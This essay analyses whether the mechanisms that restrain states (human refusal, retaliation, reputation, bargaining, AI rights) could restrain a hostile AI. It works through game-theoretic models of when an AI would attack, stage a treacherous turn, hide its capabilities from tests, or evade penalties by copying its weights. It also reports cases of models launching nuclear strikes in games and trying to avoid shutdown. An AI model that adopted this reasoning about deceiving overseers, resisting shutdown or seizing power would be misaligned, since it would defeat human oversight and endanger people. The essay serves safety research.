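The people around a leader matter even when they have no formal veto, because the leader cannot do everything alone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and that their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on power. A coup today requires soldiers who will take part, or at least not intervene. If robots and AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, and obeyed one person, that person would no longer depend on people who could refuse.

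Forethought expects public pressure for AI systems that follow the law, and does not assume that they would be blindly obedient by default. But a head of state has a legitimate claim to command the armed forces, and in a crisis a government may deploy military AI before deciding what the AI should do when the leader's orders conflict with the law. The system would also need to recognise an illegal order, which is hard in a constitutional dispute where each side claims to be acting lawfully. Officers would face the same difficulty, but they would not all decide the same way and some might hold back, whereas a single model might make the same decision in every robot.

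A leader would not need to automate a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The AI's loyalty to the leader could also be hidden. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve a particular person, and that model could pass the loyalty on to the models it helped build. Forethought notes that a whole AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems.

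Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, so extending its argument to a hostile AI is mostly an inference. It does directly discuss one such case, in which the systems that carry out a coup only pretend to share the leader's aims, and the coup may succeed for a while, until they take power for themselves. Replacing human soldiers with AI would remove the refusals that could have stopped either takeover. It would also weaken the precedent of state restraint, even if no AI were hostile, because the states in that record all depended on people to carry out their orders.

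### Agreement from people and from different models

A government could keep some of these refusals by design. Forethought recommends that orders to military AI pass through several officials or require approval from several senior officers, possibly with a judge able to veto them. It also recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent companies, so that a single hidden loyalty or flaw cannot affect every system. Such rules could cover any act that a weapons taboo would forbid, and they could work without the AI feeling any aversion to the act.

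Touchent's launch experiment gives a rough idea of how much protection would come from requiring different models to agree before a launch. In the English runs where the country was losing badly, requiring one run each of Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.2 to agree would still have allowed a launch about 87% of the time, even though the four models came from three companies. Adding Claude Haiku, which launched in only 10% of runs, as a fifth voter would have cut that to about 9%. Nearly all the protection would have come from one model that happened to behave differently.

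This calculation uses one artificial scenario, and nobody would choose military systems this way, but it suggests that buying models from different companies is not enough. Developers train their models on much of the same human writing and use similar methods, so the models may share faults even though their weights differ. A government would have to test which systems disagree in the situations that matter and give those systems a veto. It would also have to accept that they would sometimes block good orders.

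People differ from models in ways that models may not differ from one another, which is a good reason to keep requiring human agreement. But people can also become less independent of one another. Forethought describes an armed force in which most officers take advice from the same AI system because it is the best one available. Whoever controlled that system could make it tell all of them at once that a coup was under way and already had broad support. Each officer could still refuse, but their decisions would depend on a single source, so the five decision-makers in the calculation would again count as close to one independent decision-maker.

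Even a well-designed veto works only if the act requires the cooperation of the people who hold the veto. People who control a launch code can refuse to give it to an AI, but that won't stop an AI that has broken into the launch system or built its own weapon.

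## Retaliation, repeated dealings and the single decisive opportunity

An AI that can act without anyone's permission may still hold back because it fears what others would do afterwards. The theory of repeated games gives an exact condition under which that fear is enough to deter it. The condition assumes that the victim survives to retaliate, which a powerful enough AI might be able to prevent.

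### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose two enemies both have gas and decide in each round of a long war whether to use it. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of R. If only one uses gas, it gets T and its victim gets S. If both use it, each gets P. This is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each side then gets a higher payoff by using gas, whatever the other does, but if both use it, both end up worse off than if they had held back. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which tests language models on this game, uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

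When two sides deal with each other repeatedly, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose each holds back until the other uses gas, and then uses gas in every round that follows. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. δ is lower for a side that is impatient or thinks the dealings may soon end.

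A side that always holds back gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A side that uses gas now gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ) in all. Restraint is at least as good as using gas if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If a surprise gas attack were worth 100 instead of 5, the threshold would be 97/99, or about 0.98, so a side would have to care about the next round almost as much as about this one. More terrible retaliation lowers the threshold, which is the logic of nuclear deterrence. If T is still 100 but P is −100 (and S is lower still), the threshold falls to 0.485.

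Permanent retaliation is the harshest threat available in this game, so if it cannot sustain restraint, neither can a milder response such as tit for tat, which copies the other side's last move. Meeting the condition makes restraint possible, but constant gas warfare is also an equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing its conduct alone. The two sides therefore still need something like Schelling's clear line to settle on restraint.

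### When the end is in sight

Restraint is harder to sustain when both sides know which round will be the last. In a ten-round game, both sides use gas in round ten because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Holding back in round nine therefore can't prevent a gas attack in round ten, so both sides use gas in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

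Uncertainty about when the game ends can restore restraint, because another round may always follow. A perfectly patient side with the payoffs 5, 3 and 1 can rationally hold back as long as the chance of another round is at least 50%. Researchers who want to study cooperation therefore often hide which round is the last. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), each game lasts thirty rounds, but the model is told only that there is a good chance of another round.

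Players' beliefs about when a game will end matter more than when it actually ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, models kept cooperating about 90% of the time through round 15. The researchers first compared this with the prediction for a known last round, then withdrew the comparison because nobody had told the models when the game would end.

People do not fully follow backward induction. In experiments where they know which round is last, they typically still cooperate in it 10% to 20% of the time, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). That study had 25 language models play thousands of ten-round games. Some models cooperated in most of their final rounds, and their reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Others defected from the start, whatever their opponents did. The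 cooperative models may have had a disposition that did not depend on punishment, or they may have failed to reason backwards from the last round, and the study could not establish which.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), each game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after any given round. Google's Gemini became less forgiving as the chance rose, and at 75% it defected every time, as the condition above would predict for payoffs like 5, 3 and 1. OpenAI's model grew more forgiving between 10% and 25%, but a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, used nuclear weapons in Payne's crisis games whenever there was a deadline. The effect of a shorter expected future therefore seems to vary with the model and the game, so nobody could safely assume that a hostile AI would be forgiving.

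### A chance to end all retaliation

A decisive opportunity weakens deterrence because success leaves nobody to retaliate. Suppose a hostile AI gains 3 a round from restraint and has a discount factor of 0.9, so restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total. Victory is worth 100, and a failed attack is worth 0 because people would then shut the AI down. If the chance of success is p, attacking is worth 100p, which is more than restraint is worth once p exceeds 30%. The AI could therefore rationally attack even if it thought it was twice as likely to lose as to win.

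The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Value of restraint | Value of victory | Attack pays if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.95, and victory pays 10 in every round | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| A 10% chance of shutdown after each round of restraint | 16 | 100 | 16% |
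| War destroys half of what the AI wants | 30 | 50 | 60% |

Patience restrains the AI only if victory brings a one-time gain. If the gains continue over time, a patient AI also values victory more highly, and the threshold returns to 30%. An AI that wanted control of the world's computers would probably expect continuing gains from them.

The threat of shutdown can make an attack more likely, because an AI that expects to be shut down anyway has less to gain from waiting. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this threat as a fixed chance, at each step, that humans will turn the AI off unless it has already taken over. But the model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so it leaves out an AI's most obvious reason to wait, which is that the attempt might fail.

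A hostile AI whose power is growing has a good reason to cooperate for now. Suppose its chance of success is 40% today and will be 90% in five rounds. Attacking today is worth 40, while attacking after five rounds is worth about 65 (12 from the peaceful rounds and 53 from the attack). The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this switch from cooperation to attack a treacherous turn. In his example, developers test an AI in a closed environment, find that it behaves better as it becomes more capable, and release it. Their test could not distinguish an AI with good aims from one that was waiting.

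In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith describes an AI as having a "decisive strategic advantage" when it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on its motives, because the limits of its power no longer protect them. One AI might have this advantage alone, or several might have it if they worked together. Many AIs could also take over without coordinating, if each seized some power before people could correct the others.

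Carlsmith thinks people can and should prevent any single AI from gaining a decisive advantage, by spreading power widely and improving defences. But defending against a superintelligent hacker may require another superintelligent AI. The AIs that keep one another in check could then together hold that advantage, unless people also prevented them from coordinating.

### Reasons to let the chance pass

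An AI might have a decisive opportunity without knowing it. Goldstein notes that humans and AIs have never fought a war, that the weapons would be unfamiliar, and that a score on an AI benchmark does not translate into a chance of victory. This uncertainty would restrain a risk-averse AI but could make a bolder one overconfident.

The AI might also suspect a trap. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that developers staged the opportunity, in which case any attack would fail, it needs better than a 60% chance of success in the real case. If it thinks the opportunity is less than 30% likely to be real, even certain success in the real case would not justify the risk. Developers could create this doubt by staging many opportunities, although a capable AI might learn to recognise them. Suspicion restrains an AI only if it minds being caught. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept attacking a real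 company while insisting that its surroundings were simulated.

An AI that defeated humanity might still face retaliation from other AIs, which could make victory worth much less than 100. But Carlsmith points out that one AI's visible attempt could prompt others to join it, either for a share of the gains or because the first AI's defeat would weaken their own position. A war or natural disaster could also tempt many AIs to act at once, even if they had made no plan together.

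People may also get some warning. Carlsmith argues that they can learn from failed takeover attempts. Commenters on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* dispute at length how much this helps. Sam Marks, quoted in the comments, suggests that AIs may start deceiving people before they are good at it. Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that people may not learn enough, since some problems may first appear in an AI that is already too powerful to stop. The repeated game supports the defenders on one point, because an AI restrained only by fear of retaliation would pass every test in which it believed that people could still retaliate.

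States have also faced last rounds, in which they had almost no future left to protect. The German government was in this position in early 1945, yet it did not use its nerve agents. One possible reason is that other Germans still had something to lose. The Allies could have killed German civilians with gas in retaliation, and officers who expected to outlive the regime had their own futures to consider. Copies of a hostile AI that shared one aim might have no such separate interests.

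At the end of the Second World War, Germany had little left to lose. Using nerve agents might have delayed its defeat, but the Allies would still have been able to respond. Even a victorious state has to live with its neighbours afterwards, so the history of state restraint with weapons provides some evidence about actors with little left to lose, but hardly any about actors who could win once and never face retaliation.

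### Why a growing AI has trouble making promises

War destroys things that both sides want, so humans and a hostile AI should usually prefer a deal. Goldstein explains this with the bargaining model, in which two sides dispute a pot of resources. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, each can expect to get 40% of the pot (0.5 × 0.8) by fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 40% is therefore better for both than war.

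The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about their chances. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56% of the pot from war, and no division can give both sides that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and humans and AIs may analyse evidence differently. Either side might also bluff, and the other would have little experience to judge by.

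A deal can also fail when both sides agree about their chances but one of them is becoming stronger. Suppose each of two rounds has its own pot, and the winner of a war in the first round takes both pots, less the 20% that war destroys. Humans have a 90% chance of winning in the first round but only a 10% chance in the second.

Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 pots to the humans. If they wait, the AI can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the second pot from war and won't accept less, which leaves them at most 0.28. Even if the AI gave them all of the first pot, peace would bring them at most 1.28 pots.

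Both sides would gain if the AI could bind itself to take only half of the second pot. Humans would get 1.5 pots, and the AI would get 0.5 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from war now. But once the AI is stronger, nothing makes it keep that promise. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack early, which gives an AI that expects the attack a reason to strike first.

Goldstein expects the balance of power to shift quickly because AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may increasingly improve themselves. Sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones, which leave time to adjust a bargain. Agreements about an off-switch or a right to self-improvement are especially difficult because the agreement itself would shift power.

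The historical evidence for this fear is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The United States, however, did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, although that monopoly was bound to end. Power can shift without war, at least when the shift takes years and the weaker side does not expect the stronger one to destroy it.

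*Freeing Thucydides* argues that rational agents with completely opposed goals could still avoid a war by holding a lottery weighted by each side's chance of victory. With even odds, a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 50% to each side, instead of the 40% they could expect from war. This requires binding commitments, because otherwise the loser could refuse to hand over the prize. It also fails between agents that value each other's losses for their own sake, because they would want the destruction that war causes. This is another reason to train AIs without spite, as Finnveden proposes.

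Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast those capabilities grow, and varying the designs of AIs so that it would be harder for them to coordinate. Another is giving AIs the legal right to trade, which would make peace more valuable.

### Turning one conflict into many trades

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, develop this last remedy in detail. They start with a single confrontation in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, and an attack may be final, leaving no later round in which to punish it.

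A contract not to attack would not help, because whichever side won would leave no court in which the other could sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then design a vaccine, for example, in exchange for computing time to use as it wished. Courts can enforce a small exchange like this. They would also give AIs a way to deal with humans who break an agreement, which *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues they currently lack.

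Salib and Goldstein think a mere promise not to delete AIs would be less reliable than trade. Trade benefits both sides, whereas every benefit the promise gave the AI would leave humans worse off and tempt them to break it. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges both have earned more than the 5,000 available from a successful attack. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people, such as the lower levels of conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other.

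The figure of 1,667 is correct only without the discount factor, δ. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But if δ is too low, no number of exchanges is enough. An endless series of payments of 3 is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000.

This requirement is harder to meet when the two sides trade less often. With one exchange a day, 0.9994 per exchange corresponds to about 0.80 a year, so an AI that saw a 25% chance of people replacing it within the year would fall short. Hourly trade would require much less patience. Salib and Goldstein's numbers are only illustrative, but the calculation suggests that the law would have to make trade frequent and protect the AI from replacement for some time.

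In their model, an attacker also forfeits everything it has earned from trade. In a three-round version, peaceful trade earns each side 4 a round, for a total of 12, while an attacker ends with 10 however many rounds it has traded. But an AI that wanted to discover prime numbers, one of their own examples, would keep the primes it had already found. After two rounds it would have 8, and a successful attack worth 10 would raise its total to 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round, and expecting this would give each a reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the first.

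Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation in their main model needs an open-ended game. Even then, only the prospect of future trade can restrain an AI that keeps its past gains. Thousands of completed exchanges might build trust, but they would not make the next attack less profitable.

Another weakness is that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 in total, each side will trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will too. At 6,000 the figure is 50%, and at 10,000 it is about 17%. Sides that strongly distrust each other will therefore trade only if trade is worth far more than victory. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still force AIs to work for nothing, because giving up that advantage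 would be a more believable sign of good faith.

Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they may still have something even if AIs become better at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return that the lawyer could finish in half an hour, because the lawyer can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers for the same reason. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it would gain more by taking their share than by trading with them.

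*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) offers hope for trade even with an AI that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans. In its model, the AI chooses between trading with people and stealing from them, and the worst outcome requires three conditions at once, one of which is that people have no means of exit. The argument draws partly on research into bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa, where the weak could sometimes protect themselves by trading on credit, because robbers could not take goods that did not yet exist and creditors wanted their debtors to stay alive. However, an AI with a decisive opportunity might well be able to reach people wherever they went.

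Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by attacking. Their proposal is for moderately powerful AIs, and it could backfire if such an AI used its earnings to become unstoppable. They would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons. They also suggest a "dead-hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were about to lose, which would again make it possible to retaliate even in defeat. If the system destroyed half of what the AI wanted, it would raise the threshold in the basic case from 30% to 60%, although activating it by accident would cause large losses.

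These safeguards require people to know how powerful an AI is, and the AI may have a reason to hide it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Let V be what the AI gains if humans let it continue, ζ what it gives up to hide its abilities, and η the chance that a test detects the hiding. The AI gains nothing by showing its abilities and (1 − η)V − ζ by hiding them. If V is 30 and ζ is 3, the AI gains by hiding unless tests detect it at least 90% of the time. Capable AIs with good aims have the same incentive to hide, so in this model a successful test shows that an AI is powerful but not whether it is hostile.

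## Reputation when an agent can be copied, altered or replaced

People who cannot tell from a test whether an AI is hostile may judge it by its past conduct. A good reputation can also restrain an agent that wants to keep it, but only if the agent will still need that reputation after a violation and others can connect the reputation with what the agent did.

### How a state inherits the cost of a violation

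A state keeps its name and territory when its government changes. It can't move away from neighbours it has attacked, and lenders expect a new government to repay the last one's debts. Syria's new leaders inherited the country's suspended vote at the OPCW, although Assad's government had ordered the gas attacks. A leader who cares about the country's future therefore has a reason to avoid such a violation.

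Many leaders care less about reputation than this. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster (2009) points out in *The limits of reputation on compliance* that a state lasts indefinitely but the governments that decide for it do not, so a government with two years left in office has little reason to consider later damage to the state's reputation. A dictator facing a revolt may have even less time left in power.

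Other countries also have to decide whose reputation has suffered. Brewster's example is the American detention of terrorism suspects at Guantanamo Bay. If other countries blamed the Bush administration, a new president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed American voters, the repair would take several elections. If they blamed the freedom that the constitution gives a president in wartime, the damage might be impossible to repair soon. The reputation would then help others predict what the state will do, but it would hardly restrain a president, who could do little to change it.

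Renshon, Dafoe and Huth argue in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* that a reputation attaches more strongly to whoever has more influence over the decision. With an AI, this could be the user who gave an instruction, the developer who trained the model or the model itself, and outsiders often can't tell which.

### Why a hostile agent may build a good record

In a game with a known last round, backward induction leads two self-interested players to defect throughout. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about one player can restore cooperation until near the end. In the paper's model, Column thinks there is a small probability q that the other player, Row, can only play tit for tat, though Row is in fact self-interested.

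Each player gets 0 a round if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets a, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets b, which is less than 0. If Row ever departs from tit for tat, Column's doubt disappears, and both players defect and get 0 from then on. Defecting is therefore worth at most a to Row.

Suppose that n rounds remain and Column has just cooperated. If Row cooperates too, it gets at least b in this round and keeps the doubt alive. Kreps and colleagues show that the later rounds are then worth at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a to Row. Cooperating is certainly better if

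b + q(n − 2) + 3b − a > a,

or, after rearranging,

n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier for gas warfare correspond to a = 2 and b = −0.5. With these values, Row imitates a restrained player whenever more than 122 rounds remain if q is 5%, or more than 602 if q is 1%. These thresholds do not depend on the length of the game, so with q at 5% Row would imitate a restrained player for at least the first 878 rounds of a 1,000-round game. Row might well continue longer, since Kreps and colleagues note that their bound is loose. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

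Even if Column knows that Row is self-interested, Row gains by pretending otherwise as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows, and Column gains by playing along. Developers and a hostile AI could cooperate for a long time in this way, each aware of what the other was doing.

Whether doubt leads to cooperation depends on what the players are unsure about. If one player might be playing tit-for-tat, the other has a reason to cooperate, because a tit-for-tat player punishes defection. If the only doubt is whether one player enjoys mutual cooperation, both players defect throughout. If each player has this doubt about the other, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

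Column "infers nothing" from Row's good conduct until the game is nearly over, which is troubling for anyone judging an AI by its record. Until then, a truly restrained player and an imitator behave identically, so after 878 good rounds the chance that Row is truly restrained is still 5%. GPT-5.2 also had a record of restraint before its late nuclear strikes, so such a record can be a poor guide to what an AI will do in the last round.

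Good conduct is evidence of restraint only in situations where a hostile AI would probably have behaved differently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI is truly restrained, and that a hostile AI would give in to a given temptation half the time. If the AI resists once, the chance that it is truly restrained rises to about 9.5%. If it resists five such temptations, the chance rises to about 63%, assuming a hostile AI would decide independently each time. This calculation fails if a hostile AI suspects a test, because it would then resist all five.

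Kreps and colleagues also assume that both players know when the game will end. A hostile AI that found a decisive opportunity could end the game itself, so people would not know when its good record would stop predicting its behaviour. Its imitation of restraint would still help people, because they would be safe while it lasted and could use the time to improve their defences.

### What an AI's name refers to

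A name such as Claude can refer to one running copy, one set of weights or a whole family of models, and people may also associate it with the developer. A bad record can lead a user to end a copy's task, a company to withdraw a set of weights, customers to avoid a model family, or a court to fine the developer. The threat of a bad reputation restrains an AI only if the penalty would interfere with the AI's goals.

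In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) separate two problems in identifying AIs. "Thin" identity connects each of an AI's actions to a responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting agents with coherent aims of their own, so that penalties can influence the AI directly. They think both are necessary because even a careful owner cannot foresee or supervise every decision an AI makes.

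They illustrate thick identity with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does wrong, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins only want one of them to succeed, and don't mind which, Anna will confess to Betty's offences so that Betty can carry on. The law should treat the first pair as two agents and the second as one. Copies of a model might resemble either pair, depending on whether they care about one another's payments.

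### Who pays for a violation

A copy that ends after its task has the least to lose from a bad reputation. In a story by Arbel and colleagues, an AI offers to speed up a household's internet connection. Once the user accepts, the AI starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in other models, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. When federal agents arrive three months later, some of the AIs no longer exist. The household, the developers and perhaps other copies face the consequences.

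Investigators may be able to identify the model but not the copy. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that a model hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is the same for all agents of one release. *AI Identity* (2026) also points out that many agents keep no memory between sessions by default. The next copy might therefore have no information about the offence, whereas a new government usually knows what its predecessor did.

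If someone fine-tunes a model and keeps its name, what the altered copy does may damage the reputation that the unaltered copies and the original developer earned. A fingerprint of the weights would reveal the fine-tuning, but only to people who could check it, and it would not reveal new instructions given to the same weights. Other countries can easily see that a state has held an election, but a model can change without any public event. Talking to the model may not reveal the change either, since the altered model in Baines and colleagues' experiment kept endorsing its charter. If a developer changes a model gradually, it may be unclear when the old record stops applying.

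A successor model usually has a new version number, so people can see that something has changed. The old model's violations reduce trust in its developer, but the old model itself loses little if the developer was going to replace it anyway. People must also decide what went wrong, much as they do when a state commits a violation. If they blame one faulty model, a new version may restore trust quickly. If they blame the company's training methods, they will probably want to see several good models before they trust the company again. If they blame methods that the whole industry uses, switching to another company will not reassure them.

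Preserving old models might give them more of a future to protect. Arbel and colleagues note that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models have tried to avoid being shut down. In principle, people could later reward or penalise a preserved model for its past behaviour. That prospect would influence the model only if its aims concerned the future of those weights, rather than a single conversation or the success of a group of AIs.

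A stolen copy can avoid almost all of these consequences. A thief might take the weights, or the model might itself copy them to an outside computer. The stolen copy could then discard its old name, or keep it and exploit people's trust in the official copies. If people trace a violation to the weights, they can punish the developer and withdraw the official copies, but the stolen one keeps running.

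The developer's reputation suffers some damage in most of these cases, so it is the closest equivalent to a state's reputation. The risk of that damage gives the company a reason to train, test and guard its models carefully, but it gives a hostile AI a reason for restraint only while the AI needs the company to prosper.

### When shared weights make a reputation stronger

Copies of one model have the same weights, so the conduct of one is evidence about the others. One country's restraint is much weaker evidence of another's. A popular model also builds up a record far faster than a state, which may face only a few serious crises in a century. If a million independent tasks pass without a violation, we can be about 95% confident that the violation rate in tasks of that kind is below three in a million.

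Shared weights also allow a much harsher penalty. Suppose a violation is worth 5 to the copy that commits it, and each of 1,000 copies expects future benefits worth 3. If people detect the violation, they withdraw every copy. A copy that cares only about itself would gain 5 and lose 3, so even certain detection would not deter it. Copies with one shared aim would lose 3,000 between them, so a detection chance of about 0.2% would be enough to deter them.

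This is the best argument that reputation could restrain AI more effectively than it restrains states. It assumes that the copies share a stake in the future and that people are willing to withdraw a useful model after a single offence. It fails if an attack leaves no survivors able to withdraw the model.

Evidence from a million tasks is also limited because it covers ordinary tasks, whereas the dangerous situation may be rare or may never have arisen before. Touchent found that models' willingness to launch nuclear weapons changed with the language they reasoned in, so one copy's conduct is good evidence only about other copies in similar circumstances. If the copies share a hostile aim, they all have the same reason to imitate restraint, so a million good records may provide little more reassurance than one.

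Shared weights can also make a model's reputation a better predictor of its conduct but a weaker restraint on it. If people already know exactly how a model behaves, one more act will not change their opinion, so concern for its reputation gives the model no reason to hold back. Brewster's point about reputations that no government can change also applies here.

### Names, records and deposits

Several recent proposals would give AI agents a lasting identity, somewhat like a state's. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes secure digital identities, identifiers for individual copies and logs of what each agent does, but considers it too early to judge whether they will work at scale. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal for two levels of registration. The basic level would give an agent a unique identifier. The standard level would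 also record its purpose, the data it may use, how independently it acts and who is responsible for deploying it, and would offer legal protections in return. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes going further by tying each agent to legal documents that define its authority.

An identifier helps only if an agent can't easily get another one. *AI Identity* argues that anyone with an agent's weights can run more copies, so nobody can guarantee that an identity belongs to a single copy unless that identity is tied to particular hardware. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examines ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and their reviews on a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger. Anyone can cheaply register an agent or leave a review, so an entry proves only that a record exists. The paper recommends making both costly, for instance by requiring a deposit.

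A good reputation can even make cheating more tempting. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that handles other people's money. A better reputation brings it more business, which raises both its future income and the amount it could steal today. After stealing, it can start again under a new name. Let θ be the share of the money it could steal, f the fee it earns for honest work and β its discount factor. When reputation changes slowly and the agent pays no deposit, temptation grows with reputation if

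θ > f/(1 − β).

The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee in every round from now on. Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06 in their simulations. With these figures, a better reputation makes stealing more tempting if β is below about 0.91. At β = 0.9, a deposit equal to a fifth of the money handled would reverse this effect if tying up the deposit cost the agent very little.

In their model, an agent that has to start again from nothing after a theft loses more than one that keeps its name and part of its old record, so forcing it to start again is generally the better deterrent. New names that are easy to get are therefore most harmful when an agent can rebuild its reputation quickly. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes keeping permanent, signed records of misbehaviour and letting agents use their reputation as collateral for loans, but an agent can escape the penalty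 of a signed record by abandoning the name attached to it.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own but AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official acts would need a digital certificate. Like a state, it would keep its name, property and debts even if it replaced every AI working for it. Because AIs need money and computing power for almost any aim, the AIs running it would have reason to keep out others that might waste its assets or get it sued. Companies that didn't would tend to run out of money, so the survivors should mostly behave like single agents with coherent aims.

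Of these proposals, this one most resembles the way a state passes on the consequences of a violation. However, it would restrain an AI only while the AI needed its company's assets and courts could seize them. A stolen copy could act without a certificate, although it would have to obtain computing power illegally. A hostile AI that expected to take control of the world's computers would lose little by giving up a company.

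### Inspecting the agent instead of its record

Inspecting an agent could reveal its intentions even if it had no track record. Researchers in open-source game theory study agents that can read each other's decision procedures before they act. A program could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other player had committed to the same rule. Two such programs would cooperate even without earlier dealings or a later round to punish defection. Inspection could also solve the problem of imitation, because if an agent planned to defect at the end, its procedure would contain that plan.

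Language models are much harder to inspect than these programs. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can examine billions of numbers but must still infer most of its aims from its behaviour. The same weights can give different answers to the same question, so *AI Identity* warns that proof of what an agent is does not guarantee what it will do. Inspectors would also need to know that the model they examined was the one running, and that it had not started another agent to act for it.

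A hostile AI might be able to show humans its program, but humans could not do the same. They would have to reassure the AI through laws, contracts or their own past conduct.

Even successful inspection has a drawback, because an agent that can prove it will keep a promise may also be able to prove it will carry out a threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that openness can make aggressive commitments more believable, and so more attractive.

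### How credible commitments can lock in conflict

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that dispute a resource and rely on commitments instead of reputation. The model leaves reputation out because only two agents interact at a time, and it assumes that every commitment they make is fully credible.

Before two AIs, Alice and Bob, bargain over a resource, each can commit to a program that decides what to demand and what to do if they fail to agree. The program can respond to the other side's program. For example, Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise demand at least half and fight if they disagree. The AIs can also choose whether to learn about each other's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing better ways to commit. If their final demands are compatible, they divide the resource.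 If the demands are incompatible, such as 50% for Alice and 70% for Bob, each carries out its plan for a failed negotiation, which may mean war.

In a research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk explains how two AIs could get into this position without wanting a war. Suppose each can bind a successor to demand 60%, but the other side learns of this only after a delay. Both may commit before either learns what the other has done, and because the commitments are credible, neither can back down.

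A calculation shows why an AI might take this risk. Suppose two uncommitted sides split the resource equally. If only one side has committed to demanding 60%, the other accepts 40%. If both have committed, they fight a war that is worth 30% of the resource to each. Let p be the chance that the other side has committed. Committing is worth 30p + 60(1 − p), and staying uncommitted is worth 40p + 50(1 − p). Committing is better whenever p is below 50%, so if each side thinks the other will probably stay uncommitted, both will commit and fight.

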